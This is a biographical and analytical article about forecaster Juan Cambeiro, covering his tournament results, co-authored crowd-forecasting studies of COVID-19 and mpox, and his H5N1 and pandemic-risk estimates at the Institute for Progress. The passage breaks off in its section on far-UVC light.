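# Juan Cambeiro: from competitive forecasting to biosecurity policy

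## Education, posts and tournament results

Juan Cambeiro is a forecaster and public-health researcher who studied biology and then epidemiology in New York. During the COVID-19 pandemic he finished at or near the top of several contests that score people on the accuracy of the probabilities they assign to future events. He has worked as an analyst for the forecasting website Metaculus, forecast for the company Good Judgment, and written on biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks) as a fellow of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank focused on US science and technology policy.

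Nearly everything public about Cambeiro's career comes from him, his employers or fellow forecasters. The fullest account is his undated résumé. It lists his job at IFP, which he started in June 2022, and a degree expected in May 2023, so he presumably wrote it between those months.

### Biology, then epidemiology

Cambeiro earned a BA in biological sciences in June 2021 from Hunter College in New York, where he held a full merit scholarship as a student of Macaulay Honors College, the honours college of the City University of New York. From April 2017 to July 2021, he was also a research assistant in Hunter's Bratu Lab. The work concerned messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell reads to make a protein. A developing fruit-fly egg moves certain messenger RNAs to particular spots, so that the proteins appear in the right place and the embryo develops a front and a back. Other molecules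 bind to the RNA and direct this movement, and Cambeiro examined where and when they have to act and how they interact.

According to IFP's staff biography, *Juan Cambeiro*, he assisted with clinical research at three New York medical centres: NYU Langone, Weill Cornell and Columbia. The biography gives no years or projects, and Cambeiro did not list any of the three posts on his résumé.

He then enrolled for a Master of Public Health in epidemiology at Columbia's Mailman School, with a certificate in applied biostatistics and data science. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) lists him as a co-author affiliated with both Metaculus and Columbia's epidemiology department, which gives the biographies some outside support. It is less clear whether he finished the degree. The IFP biography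 still describes him as a current student, but its heading calls him a former fellow, so someone updated the heading and not the text.

In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cambeiro wrote that he was "by no means a biosecurity expert" but had a biology background and some experience forecasting COVID-19.

### Metaculus, Good Judgment and IFP

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events by giving a probability or a range of dates or numbers. The site combines the answers into a community forecast and scores people once the outcome is known. Users also write the questions. Cambeiro, posting as juancambeiro, wrote *When will Omicron become the predominant SARS-CoV-2 variant in the U.S.?* (2021), which opened on 27 November 2021 and drew 208 forecasters. Their combined forecast was 22 December, three days after the actual date of 19 December. The question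 stayed open until mid-January, so the gap doesn't show how early they reached that forecast.

Cambeiro's résumé lists him as a "Biosciences Analyst" at Metaculus from March 2020, overseeing work on COVID-19 and biosecurity. He may not have held that position so early, since the hosts of the forecasting podcast Global Guessing (2021) introduced him in July 2021 as a student and a Metaculus "summer analyst". Perhaps he began as an ordinary user or a part-timer in March 2020 and later combined the two roles on his résumé. By April 2022, he was listing Metaculus as his affiliation on research.

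Good Judgment Inc. is a commercial forecasting firm. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, University of Pennsylvania psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers founded it in 2015, after their team of non-specialists far outperformed its rivals in a government-sponsored tournament. The firm gives its best forecasters the title Superforecaster, which it treats as a trademark, as in its newsletter item *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*. According to *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by the funder Open Philanthropy, the first Superforecasters were the most accurate 1–2% of entrants in government-funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Since then the firm has added the top handful of forecasters from Good Judgment Open, its public site.

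Cambeiro says he began working as a Superforecaster in January 2021, which fits the second route, since his best results on the public site came in 2020. He describes making hundreds of forecasts on a wide range of subjects, with a focus on COVID-19 and geopolitics.

He joined IFP as a Biosecurity Fellow in June 2022 to write a report on how to make buildings more resistant to pathogens. IFP was already working with Metaculus as a partner in its *Biosecurity Tournament*, which opened on 9 June 2022 with a $25,000 prize pool. The tournament's description does not connect Cambeiro with the partnership. His latest dated item at IFP is a policy response of 9 November 2023. The biographies list no post after the fellowship.

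### The Brier score

Most of Cambeiro's results are on Good Judgment's sites, which use the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and so a 30% chance of not happening, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 if it happens and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

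Squaring the errors encourages forecasters to report their honest estimates. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected score is 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score.

A forecaster who knows the exact odds would set q = p, and the same formula then gives an average score of 2p(1 − p). This is about 0.1 for an event with a 95% chance and 0.42 for one with a 70% chance. A person who picks hard questions will therefore have a worse score than an equally able person who picks easy ones, which matters a good deal for Cambeiro's numbers.

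Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Covid Recovery 31 March 2022* (2022) gives a rough key to the scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Scores below 0.1 count as highly accurate, and those from 0.1 to 0.2 as accurate with some uncertainty. Scores from 0.2 to 0.6 are a grey zone, and anything above 0.6 means the forecasters were confident of the wrong outcome. The score covers the whole time a question is open, so forecasters do better if they move to the right answer early and stay there.

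### Contest placings

Cambeiro's biographies credit him with first place in a COVID-19 tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. This is their most eye-catching claim and the hardest to confirm. Samotsvety, a small invited group of forecasters to which he belongs, calls it "IARPA's FOCUS Tournament on COVID-19 forecasting" in its list of members. Global Guessing (2021) used nearly the same words when he returned to the podcast that December. His résumé lists it as "IARPA's Focus 2.0 COVID Forecasting Tournament". All three descriptions could easily have come from Cambeiro himself.

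The official purpose of IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* programme was to study claims about what would have happened if someone had acted differently, the kind of claim that analysts make after an intelligence failure. Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA tested the methods behind such claims by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA's description of the programme does not mention a COVID-19 contest.

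A likelier setting is a coronavirus tournament at the University of Pennsylvania. On 24 April 2020, Barra (2020), in *COVID-19 Forecasting Tournament*, forwarded Tetlock's invitation to an academic mailing list. Entrants could compare themselves with benchmarks ranging from "dart-tossing chimps" (random guessing) to Superforecasters. Sign-up closed on 27 April, and the web address began with "gjp2", which looks like short for Good Judgment Project 2.0. Two other Samotsvety members list placings in a "GJP 2.0" COVID-19 tournament, and one entrant in a private GJP 2.0 contest recalled that Cambeiro won it.

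*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote and IARPA helped fund, names FOCUS as one of the exercises in which the study's recruits had excelled. This also links Tetlock's group to FOCUS, so FOCUS and GJP 2.0 are probably two names for one contest, and "Focus 2.0" looks like a blend of them. No statement from IARPA or the Penn team confirms this inference.

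The size of the achievement is also uncertain, because neither IARPA's description nor the invitation gives the questions, the number of entrants or the scoring rule. One Samotsvety member reports placing seventh for initial accuracy and another reports placing fourth for both initial and final accuracy, so GJP 2.0 seems to have ranked initial and final forecasts separately. A first place could refer to either ranking.

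The results on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret. Samotsvety credits Cambeiro with first place in the site's US Election 2020 challenge, which his résumé also lists, and second place in its In the News 2020 challenge. The election win is useful evidence because elections were outside the subject he was training in. The only clue to the number of competitors is indirect, as another Samotsvety member reports beating 7,000 people in the 2021 In the News challenge.

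The podcast hosts said he was first in the site's Coronavirus Outbreak challenge for 2020 and second overall by July 2021. In December they called him the "former first-place" COVID-19 forecaster. By May 2023 Samotsvety listed him third and noted that he had been first while he was active. Third place is the best documented of his pandemic placings. *Leonard Barrett*, a staff profile at the Federation of American Scientists, puts the field at almost 7,000 forecasters over two years.

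A forecaster could have ranked high in a 2020 contest, or even won it, with forecasts that were far from the truth. In August 2020, in an exercise separate from the spring tournament, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people with excellent forecasting records how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. The median answer was 280,000, but the toll was just under 379,000.

### How good is 0.25?

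Samotsvety also gives Cambeiro's overall Brier score on Good Judgment Open as 0.25, about a fifth lower than the median of 0.317 (lower is better). This corresponds to a small difference in probability. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer about 65% would score 0.25, and one who always gave it about 60% would score 0.317.

Samotsvety lists such figures for twelve members, and only one has a weaker ratio than Cambeiro. This is a strong group to be near the bottom of, and the overall figure takes in every topic he tried, while a challenge covers a single theme. The other members' figures also show how slippery the comparison is:

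| Forecaster | Brier score | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.63 |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| Juan Cambeiro | 0.25 | 0.317 | 0.79 |
| @belikewater | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 |

The medians differ because each person answered different questions. Cambeiro beats Kapur and loses to @belikewater on the raw score, but loses to Kapur and beats @belikewater on the ratio. The ratio is fairer because it makes some allowance for hard questions, but it still depends on who else answered them. Half the forecasters on an obscure economic question may be specialists, while a question about headline news also attracts people with no expertise.

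Timing also distorts scores. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* argues that the usual scores do not account for when a forecast was made as intended. If scoring starts with a person's first forecast, someone who joins late skips the weeks when the answer was most uncertain. Forecasters who stop updating can also end up with higher, and therefore worse, scores. Samotsvety remarks that the score of one member, Sam Glover, rose significantly after he became inactive in late 2021, presumably because his old forecasts still counted after news had made them outdated. Inactivity could also explain some of Cambeiro's 0.25, but the published figures are not enough to check this.

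Luck is even harder to remove, especially with COVID-19 questions. Cases, hospital admissions and deaths rise and fall together, so one good prediction about a winter wave can lead to accurate forecasts on a dozen questions, which a leaderboard counts as separate successes.

A cleaner test is to give everyone the same questions at the same time, as Karger and colleagues did in June 2021. They had 1,284 online participants and 17 Superforecasters predict ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median Superforecaster scored −0.87, against −0.53 for ordinary participants competing for a prize under the Brier score. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The Superforecasters also spent a median of 135 minutes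 on the survey, against 41, so the difference in scores could reflect talent, effort or both. All 17 had earned the title in the original government tournament, before Good Judgment began recruiting people like Cambeiro from its public site.

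## Crowd forecasts of COVID-19 and mpox at Metaculus

Cambeiro seems to have been a moderator at Metaculus before he oversaw its work on COVID-19 and biosecurity as its Biosciences Analyst. Early in the pandemic, Metaculus opened a separate site for questions about outbreaks. In *Pandemic Metaculus and new moderators*, Tamay introduced three new staff members who would guide the forecasting there, including "Juan", a biotechnology student in New York who worked in an RNA lab. The announcement mentions the city's empty streets, so it probably dates from spring 2020, which supports the March 2020 start date on his résumé.

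At Metaculus, Cambeiro co-wrote several papers with Thomas McAndrew's group at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. The papers are about whether forecasts that combine many people's probability judgments can match the computer models that health agencies normally use. Two use the same COVID-19 surveys from 2021, and a third covers the 2022 outbreak of mpox, then called monkeypox. Cambeiro also co-wrote studies of forecasts about COVID-19 vaccines and the first Omicron wave.

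The three papers score the pooled forecasts and those of unnamed individuals, so they don't show Cambeiro's own accuracy. If he took part, he was one forecaster among hundreds. Lehigh researchers were the lead authors on all three. Cambeiro is fourth of nine authors on the first paper, third of eight on the second and twelfth of thirteen on the third.

### Six COVID-19 surveys

*Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) reports monthly surveys from January to June 2021 that asked users of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open about the next few weeks of the US epidemic. The questions covered weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, first and full vaccinations, and the share of variants able to evade immunity. In all, 404 people (71 from Metaculus) made 2,021 forecasts on 33 questions. Each survey stayed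 open for about 12 days, and people could revise their answers until it closed.

Participants gave a range of possible values with probabilities attached, which the researchers expressed as quantiles. If someone's 25% quantile is 300,000 cases, they think there is a one-in-four chance of fewer than 300,000. The researchers built a single consensus forecast by averaging everyone's values at each quantile, with equal weights.

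The median of this consensus was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual predictions overall and 75% of those about deaths. In the May survey, it was more accurate than all 59 individual forecasts of deaths. Pooling therefore protects against relying on a bad forecaster, but more than a third of individual predictions were still more accurate.

Accuracy depended on the question. The consensus forecast missed weekly deaths by 7% on average and the share of immune-evading variants by 57%, perhaps because forecasters had little information about variants. Its error on cases fell from 58% in January to 15% in June, but this is only weak evidence of learning. The May error was 73%, the largest on any question that was not about variants, and a second measure that also accounts for the width of the forecast range showed no clear trend.

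Codi and colleagues compared the crowd's forecasts of cases and deaths with those from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts whose ensemble combined up to 48 computer models. The crowd's average error was 33.5% on cases and 7% on deaths, compared with 32.8% and 10% for the Hub. The crowd was more accurate than the Hub on three of six forecasts of cases and four of six forecasts of deaths.

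The paper's abstract describes the crowd as "often outperforming computational models", but these results are closer to a tie, since a coin tossed twelve times gives seven or more heads 39% of the time. The January survey produced the crowd's best result, an error of 0.1% on deaths, but that comparison may have been unfair to the models because the survey closed six days after their deadline.

Several co-authors, including Cambeiro, worked for one of the two forecasting companies, and Tamay Besiroglu of Metaculus declared that he owned stock in the company. The forecasts are public, so outsiders can check the results.

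### Mixing people with models

A crowd that is only as accurate as the models could still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so averaging removes only 5% of the variance when ρ is 0.9 but 35% when ρ is 0.3. Computer models tend to have highly correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that disease-forecasting ensembles often amount to a few families of similar models, so adding another similar model brings little benefit.

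In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) combined predictions from 68 Metaculus users, 323 Good Judgment Open users and 46 computer models, and tested the combination on the twelve forecasts of cases and deaths from the same surveys. This time they excluded human predictions made after the models' deadline, which makes the comparison fairer.

They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. It penalises a forecast for giving a wide range and, more heavily, for missing the outcome. For example, if an 80% range runs from 100,000 to 150,000 cases and the true number is 160,000, the width adds 50,000 points. The miss of 10,000 is multiplied by ten and adds 100,000, for a total of 150,000. The full score is a weighted average of these penalties for several ranges and the error of the forecast's middle value.

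Missing forecasts were the main practical problem. The average person skipped 71% of the forecasts, while the average model skipped 34%. The researchers tried dropping every person or model with a missing forecast. They also tried two looser rules for whom to keep, each with five ways of estimating the missing values from other people's forecasts. They tested weighting the forecasts equally and weighting them based on past scores.

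The mixture improved forecasts of cases. The best of ten versions lowered the average score by 8,624 points compared with the models alone. The simplest version, with equal weights and no estimated values, lowered it by about 2,800 points, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the best version after seeing the results. For deaths, most versions were about as good as the models alone or somewhat worse.

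The two papers differ on how well the crowd forecasts deaths. Codi and colleagues found that the crowd did best on deaths, and suggested that people are good at learning how cases, hospital admissions and deaths move together. McAndrew and colleagues thought that models have the advantage because they use reported cases as an early signal of deaths, and weren't sure that people had done so. The difference could come from the scoring rule or the stricter deadline, and six forecasts of deaths are too few to support either explanation.

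Other research favours the second paper. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies from Germany, Poland and the UK in which crowds forecast COVID-19 cases more accurately than models but deaths less accurately. McAndrew and colleagues recommended asking people to forecast cases and feeding their answers into a model that predicts deaths.

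Both papers cover a period in which US cases and deaths were mostly falling. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a crowd can spot the start or peak of a wave, when a hospital would most want a forecast.

### The 2022 mpox outbreak

Models have little data to learn from when an outbreak is new, so human judgment might be most useful then. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made between 19 May and 31 July 2022. Three questions asked for the number of confirmed and suspected cases in Europe, the US and Canada by 1 July. Two more asked how many countries and US states would report a case. (Cambeiro separately made his own forecast of the US outbreak in Asterisk's *Modeling the End of Monkeypox*.)

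The sixth question was whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency before 2023. It did so on 23 July. The crowd's median probability was 39% three weeks before the declaration and 40% one week before. The researchers left this question out of the comparison with models, which could not forecast it.

For the other five, they averaged everyone's probability curves with equal weights and compared the result with three simple models. A random walk assumes that the count will stay where it is, with more uncertainty each week. An autoregressive model predicts each week's count as a fixed multiple of the last, and a doubling-time model assumes exponential growth. The three models were meant to mimic ways people might extrapolate. A serious epidemiological model would have been harder to beat.

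The crowd beat all three models when forecasting two to eight weeks ahead, both on its median and on the weighted interval score, but did worse than the random walk at one week. The random walk assumes no change, which causes little error over one week but makes its forecasts far too low over two months of a growing outbreak. Its range may also have been too narrow. As described in the paper, the model initially assumes weekly changes of around one case, and there were only a few weeks of data to correct this in an outbreak adding hundreds of cases a week. Too narrow a range would worsen its interval score but not its median.

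Most individuals guessed too low on all five questions, except on Canada in the last days before the deadline. Earlier mpox outbreaks had been far smaller, so people had little reason to expect such a large one. The researchers also suspected anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number one has just seen. On the case questions, the value a person thought most likely correlated with the latest count at 0.72 to 0.76 for forecasts one to three weeks ahead. A sensible forecaster would also raise an estimate as the count rose, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of anchoring.

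The answer scale may have helped some of these low guesses. Metaculus used a logarithmic scale for the three case questions, which put 1,000 halfway between 100 and 10,000. A curve that looked symmetrical around 1,000 and reached down to 100 therefore also reached up to 10,000. Forecasters may not have meant to give so much weight to very large outbreaks, but the long upper tail covered the true number and improved their scores.

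This explanation is plausible but unproven. Forecasts on the logarithmic scale scored better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). All the questions on the logarithmic scale were about cases, and both questions on the ordinary scale were about places, so the subject could also explain the difference. McAndrew and colleagues proposed an experiment that would ask people the same questions on both scales.

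The crowd's range also stayed wide as the deadline approached. With one week left, the crowd still gave a 10% chance that Canada's total would be 38 or fewer, although the country already had 260 cases. One user complained, "About 35% of the community weight is on impossible numbers". The researchers partly blamed the website, which did not let people give any value a probability of zero.

Old forecasts may be an equally good explanation. The typical user made their last forecast only a week after their first, and the pool weighted everyone equally, so guesses from early June probably still counted in late June. Averaging probability curves also keeps every value that any forecaster thought possible. The COVID-19 papers averaged quantiles instead, which usually gives a narrower range.

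### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Pooled human judgment did worse in a more recent test. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. Across 16 weekly markets on US flu hospitalisations, Polymarket's forecasts were worse than those of more than three-quarters of the individual models in FluSight, the flu forecasting project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

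Dudley and Magdaleno also looked for the best way to combine the market's forecasts with those of FluSight's ensemble, much as *Chimeric forecasting* had combined human and model forecasts. The best combination gave the market no weight under two scoring rules and 18% under a third, where the gain was negligible. For measles, a standard statistical model that used only past case counts beat the market in every month they studied.

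In the first flu market, traders also put 7.84% of the probability on impossible totals, those below the number already recorded, and this share never quite reached zero in later weeks. So the design of Metaculus's website can't fully explain the problem.

These results suggest that not every crowd forecasts well, but they don't overturn the COVID-19 findings. The traders exchanged only $15,000 to $25,000 in an average week and probably knew less about epidemics than the teams behind the models. The two forecasting sites in the Lehigh studies offered their users training and feedback on their accuracy.

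Experts have done better at forecasting Ebola. Munday and colleagues interviewed 15 Ebola specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019 and 2020, and the specialists' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as those of two mathematical models. The models were better at ranking areas by risk. The experts gave the town of Beni no chance of having 20 or more cases in January, and it had 22.

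McAndrew's group found a similar mixture of strengths when it asked 114 public health officials and other specialists to predict Pennsylvania's 2024/25 flu season, with five minutes per question. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) reported that the specialists gave only a 3% chance to an implausibly low peak of under 200 hospitalisations, while a simple model gave it 21%. But the model gave slightly more probability than the specialists did to the actual peak of 4,318 (7% against 5%).

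### The Biosecurity Tournament

While the surveys covered the next few weeks, the Biosecurity Tournament, which Cambeiro says he launched, covered risks up to a decade away. Metaculus ran it with IFP and Guarding Against Pandemics, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit that supplied the $25,000 in prizes. An update on the tournament, *Biosecurity Tournament Hidden Period Over* (juancambeiro, 2023), appeared under his username.

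The aim was to help researchers and policymakers decide where to put money and attention, especially against global biological disasters. Metaculus first asked, among other questions, whether a new pathogen would kill more than 25 million people between 2022 and 2031, and when a handheld genetic sequencer would cost less than $250.

Metaculus set aside $15,000 for a two-year phase and $10,000 for a ten-year phase. Forecasting on both was due to end in December 2024, but the long-term questions will not resolve until 2032. For roughly the first two months of most questions, the site hid the crowd's forecast so that people would think for themselves. It also compressed the scores to spread the prizes more widely, because a few top forecasters had taken much of the money in earlier tournaments. It divided each total by one-twentieth of the number of questions, or 1.9 for the 38 questions listed.

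The short phase has a final leaderboard. In February 2025 Metaculus shared a post from a forecaster who finished 31st and won $103. An analysis of the crowd's accuracy would be more useful to a policymaker than the ranking, but Metaculus does not appear to have published one.

The long phase will be hard to learn from even in 2032. If one person gave the 25-million-death pathogen a 1% chance and another gave it 4%, and it never appears, their Brier scores will be 0.0002 and 0.0032. These are almost the same, although the second person thought the pathogen four times as likely.

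## Pandemic forecasts and policy papers at the Institute for Progress

In February 2023, Cambeiro estimated in an IFP report, *What Are the Odds H5N1 Is Worse Than COVID-19?*, that H5N1 bird flu had about a 4% chance of starting a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within a year. The virus had infected hundreds of millions of birds since 2021 and had probably spread among mink on a Spanish farm in October 2022. Mink worried him because human and bird flu viruses can combine in them.

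### Base rates for H5N1

Cambeiro began with reference classes, sets of comparable past events whose frequency gives a starting probability. Five flu pandemics had begun since 1900, a rate of 5/122, or about 4% a year. Only the 1918 Spanish flu had killed on the scale of COVID-19, so the rate for pandemics that deadly was 1/122, or about 0.8% a year.

H5N1 itself had never caused a pandemic, so a simple count would put its risk at zero. Forecasters often handle such cases with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n tries, and every underlying rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it happens on the next try is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Cambeiro counted from 1996, when scientists discovered the modern form of the virus. With no pandemics in 27 years, the rule gives a 1/29 chance, or 3.4%, for the next year.

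The estimated yearly risk of an H5N1 pandemic depends on when the count starts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *H5N1*, a blog post from around the start of 2025, the virus first turned up in Scottish chickens in 1959. Counting from then gives 1/66, or 1.5%. Cambeiro called his two methods "very rough" and concluded only that the yearly risk was probably at least 1%.

### Eight steps to a pandemic

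He then split the path to a severe pandemic into eight steps, each conditional on the one before:

| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 has spread between non-human mammals | 95% | 95% |
| It has spread among them in long chains, or soon will | 90% | 86% |
| It has gained changes that help it spread through the air, or soon will | 85% | 73% |
| It can spread at least somewhat between humans | 40% | 29% |
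| Each human case infects more than one other on average (R0 above 1) | 20% | 5.8% |
| Containment fails and it spreads globally | 90% | 5.2% |
| It causes at least 10,000 confirmed deaths | 95% | 5.0% |
| It becomes as bad as COVID-19 or worse | 80% | 4.0% |

The result depends most on the two steps about human transmission, which multiply to 8%, while the other six multiply to about 50%. If Cambeiro had chosen 20% and 10% for those two steps, the final answer would have been 1%, and with 60% and 30% it would have been 9%. He had no good data for either and described the numbers as "the author's best guesses given his forecasting experience". His only argument for his 20% estimate was that a virus poorly adapted to humans rarely reaches an R0 above 1.

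He also wrote that nobody had observed H5N1 spreading between people. A forecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten counted six probable instances, the last in 2007, none of which led to sustained spread. That history supports a probability higher than 40% for some transmission between people, but lower than 20% for enough transmission to start a pandemic.

Another weakness is that the steps don't match the conclusion's one-year timeframe. Several concern what has happened or "will soon" happen, and the two decisive ones have no deadline. If the virus took five years to adapt to humans, every step could be right and the one-year figure could still be too high.

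A post on Astral Codex Ten praised the chain of probabilities but favored lower values at a few of the steps. It said the 4% "feels high now", because Metaculus gave only a 5% chance of any H5N1 pandemic in 2025 and most flu pandemics are milder than COVID-19. Cambeiro's first six steps multiply to a 5.2% chance of a pandemic, which is close to the Metaculus figure. The difference is in severity, since his last two steps imply that 76% of H5N1 pandemics would be as bad as COVID-19, compared with one in five flu pandemics since 1900. Using one in five would have cut his forecast to about 1%.

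Cambeiro expected a severe pandemic because H5N1 had killed a large share of the people known to have caught it. He considered the World Health Organization's fatality rate of 56% too high, since mild cases often go uncounted, but thought the real rate was probably above 10%. According to Astral Codex Ten, even a rate above 10% was unlikely for a pandemic strain.

### H5N1 since 2023

The virus had reached US dairy cattle by early 2024 and later spread to herds in at least 16 states. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), which reproduces a bulletin from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, reports 76 human cases in the US between April 2024 and 27 November 2026. Of these people, 46 had been exposed to dairy cattle and 24 to poultry. *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026) gives 1,005 cases worldwide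 from 2003 to early October 2026, compared with 887 in Cambeiro's report.

CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports three deaths among 75 US cases and no spread between people in the country. One of the three was a Washington State farm worker, the first person to die after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). Both agencies rate the risk to the general public as low.

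The outbreak in cattle suggests that Cambeiro was right to expect sustained spread among mammals. His fatality estimate looks too high for the strains now in the US, where 4% of known patients have died and mild infections have probably gone undetected. A pandemic strain could be more or less deadly than these.

As with the long-term questions in the Biosecurity Tournament, the absence of a pandemic is very weak evidence about whether the 4% forecast was right. Someone who initially thought 4% and 1% equally likely to be correct should, after a year without a pandemic, give the 4% forecast a 49% chance of being correct, or 0.96/(0.96 + 0.99). If the risk had stayed at 4% a year, the chance of reaching late 2026 without a pandemic would have been about 86%.

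### The $640 billion argument

Cambeiro multiplied the 4% probability by $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the US, to get an expected cost of $640 billion. He considered this a minimum because H5N1 would probably be deadlier than COVID-19 and the calculation leaves out the risk in later years. The result is only as reliable as the probability used, and a 1% chance would give $160 billion.

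He recommended expanding testing and genetic sequencing, especially in Asia and Africa, and preparing to mass-produce an H5N1 vaccine. He also wanted governments to vaccinate as many birds as possible, avoid experiments that make the virus more transmissible, and spend more on preventing pandemics in general.

His most concrete proposal was to ban mink farms or buy them out. The US fur industry valued its mink pelts at only $80 million, compared with his estimated expected cost of $640 billion. If closing the farms reduced that cost by even 0.05%, it would save $320 million, or $80 million if the expected cost were a quarter of his estimate. The case for a buyout therefore doesn't depend much on whether the 4% figure is right.

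### The next decade

In *What Comes After COVID*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Cambeiro considered pandemics of every kind and asked whether a new pathogen would start one between 2023 and 2032 and kill more than 20 million people within three years. He used excess deaths, those above the number normally expected, because official counts miss many victims.

He listed twelve pandemics and smaller outbreaks since 1900, of which only the Spanish flu and COVID-19 met this definition. HIV/AIDS has killed more than 20 million people, but over a much longer time. Two events in 123 years is about 1.6% a year, which he multiplied by ten to get 16% a decade. Compounding the yearly risk instead gives 15% (1 − (1 − 2/123)¹⁰).

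The death threshold affects the estimate more than the compounding does. The Economist estimated that COVID-19 killed 20.3 million people, so the pandemic only just qualifies. The similar question in the Biosecurity Tournament used a threshold of 25 million deaths, which would leave one event and halve the starting estimate to 8%. Two events are also too few for a precise estimate. If pandemics occur at random at a constant rate, two in 123 years are consistent with a probability of about 2% to 44% per decade (a 95% interval).

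Cambeiro lowered his estimate to 13% to account for better hygiene and general health, then to 10% for faster detection, vaccines and treatments, to 8.5% for better medical care, and to 7.5% for the possible use of masks and distancing. He then raised it to 12% to account for laboratory leaks, to 16% for the risk that someone deliberately engineers a pathogen, and to 19% for more contact between humans and animals and the speed of air travel.

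Laboratory leaks and engineered pathogens account for 8.5 of the 11.5 points he added. He pointed to the growing number of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and the spread of biotechnology tools, but didn't explain how he derived the size of each adjustment from them. Some of the adjustments may count the same thing twice, because COVID-19, which supplies half of the starting estimate, happened in a world that already had widespread air travel, modern medicine and many such laboratories.

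He also estimated which type of microbe would be responsible if a pandemic did occur:

| Type of microbe | Share of the 12 past events | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza virus | 41.7% | 47.2% |
| Coronavirus | 25.0% | 20.8% |
| Other known virus family | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Bacterium, fungus or unknown virus family | 8.3% | 9.0% |

Cambeiro first gave more weight to influenza and coronaviruses, since each had caused one of the two largest pandemics. He then reversed part of the increase because scientists have experience making vaccines against both, but have no prototype vaccine for 11 of the 26 virus families that infect humans. He kept some of the increase for influenza because flu viruses were then spreading among mammals.

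### Do the two forecasts agree?

A 19% chance over a decade averages about 2% a year, half of what Cambeiro gave H5N1 alone for a single year. If the H5N1 risk stayed at 4% every year, the chance over the decade would be 34%, which would contradict the essay. Both forecasts can hold if the first year was unusually dangerous and the risk from all pathogens averaged no more than about 1.9% a year in the years after. Cambeiro expected the H5N1 risk to fall if outbreaks in birds and infections of other species returned to normal levels.

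The influenza forecasts are more narrowly consistent. Multiplying 19% by 47.2% gives a 9% chance of a flu pandemic on this scale during the decade. A 4% risk in the first year leaves only about 0.6% a year afterwards for all strains of flu, including H5N1. That is below the historical 0.8%, but not unreasonable if one believed that better health and medicine had more than halved the danger. It is harder to reconcile with the later spread of H5N1 to cattle, when the virus might have retreated instead.

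### Far-UVC light

IFP lists four policy papers under Cambeiro's name, besides the H5N1 report and a comment on AI and biosecurity. Three of them responded to requests for information, which US agencies use to invite public comments before setting a policy or programme.

The earliest paper is *Response to the EPA's Request for Information on Better Indoor Air Quality*, from December 2022, which he signed with Alec Stapp and Britt Lampert. They urged the Environmental Protection Agency to support far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200–230 nanometres. Conventional germicidal lamps emit light at 254 nanometres, which can cause cancer and cataracts. Far-UVC damages microbes but doesn't get through the outer, non-living layers of the skin and eyes, so filtered lamps could run while people are in the room.

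Their main evidence was an experiment in which researchers continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour. Far-UVC lamps cut the airborne bacteria by more than 98% within five minutes, which IFP described as equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. When a source keeps releasing microbes, their steady concentration is inversely proportional to the rate of removal. A 98.4% reduction therefore requires raising that rate from three air changes an hour to 3/0.016, or about 187, and the lamps supplied the equivalent of 184. This figure makes the benefit sound larger than it is, since 30 air changes an hour would already have cut the concentration by 90%.

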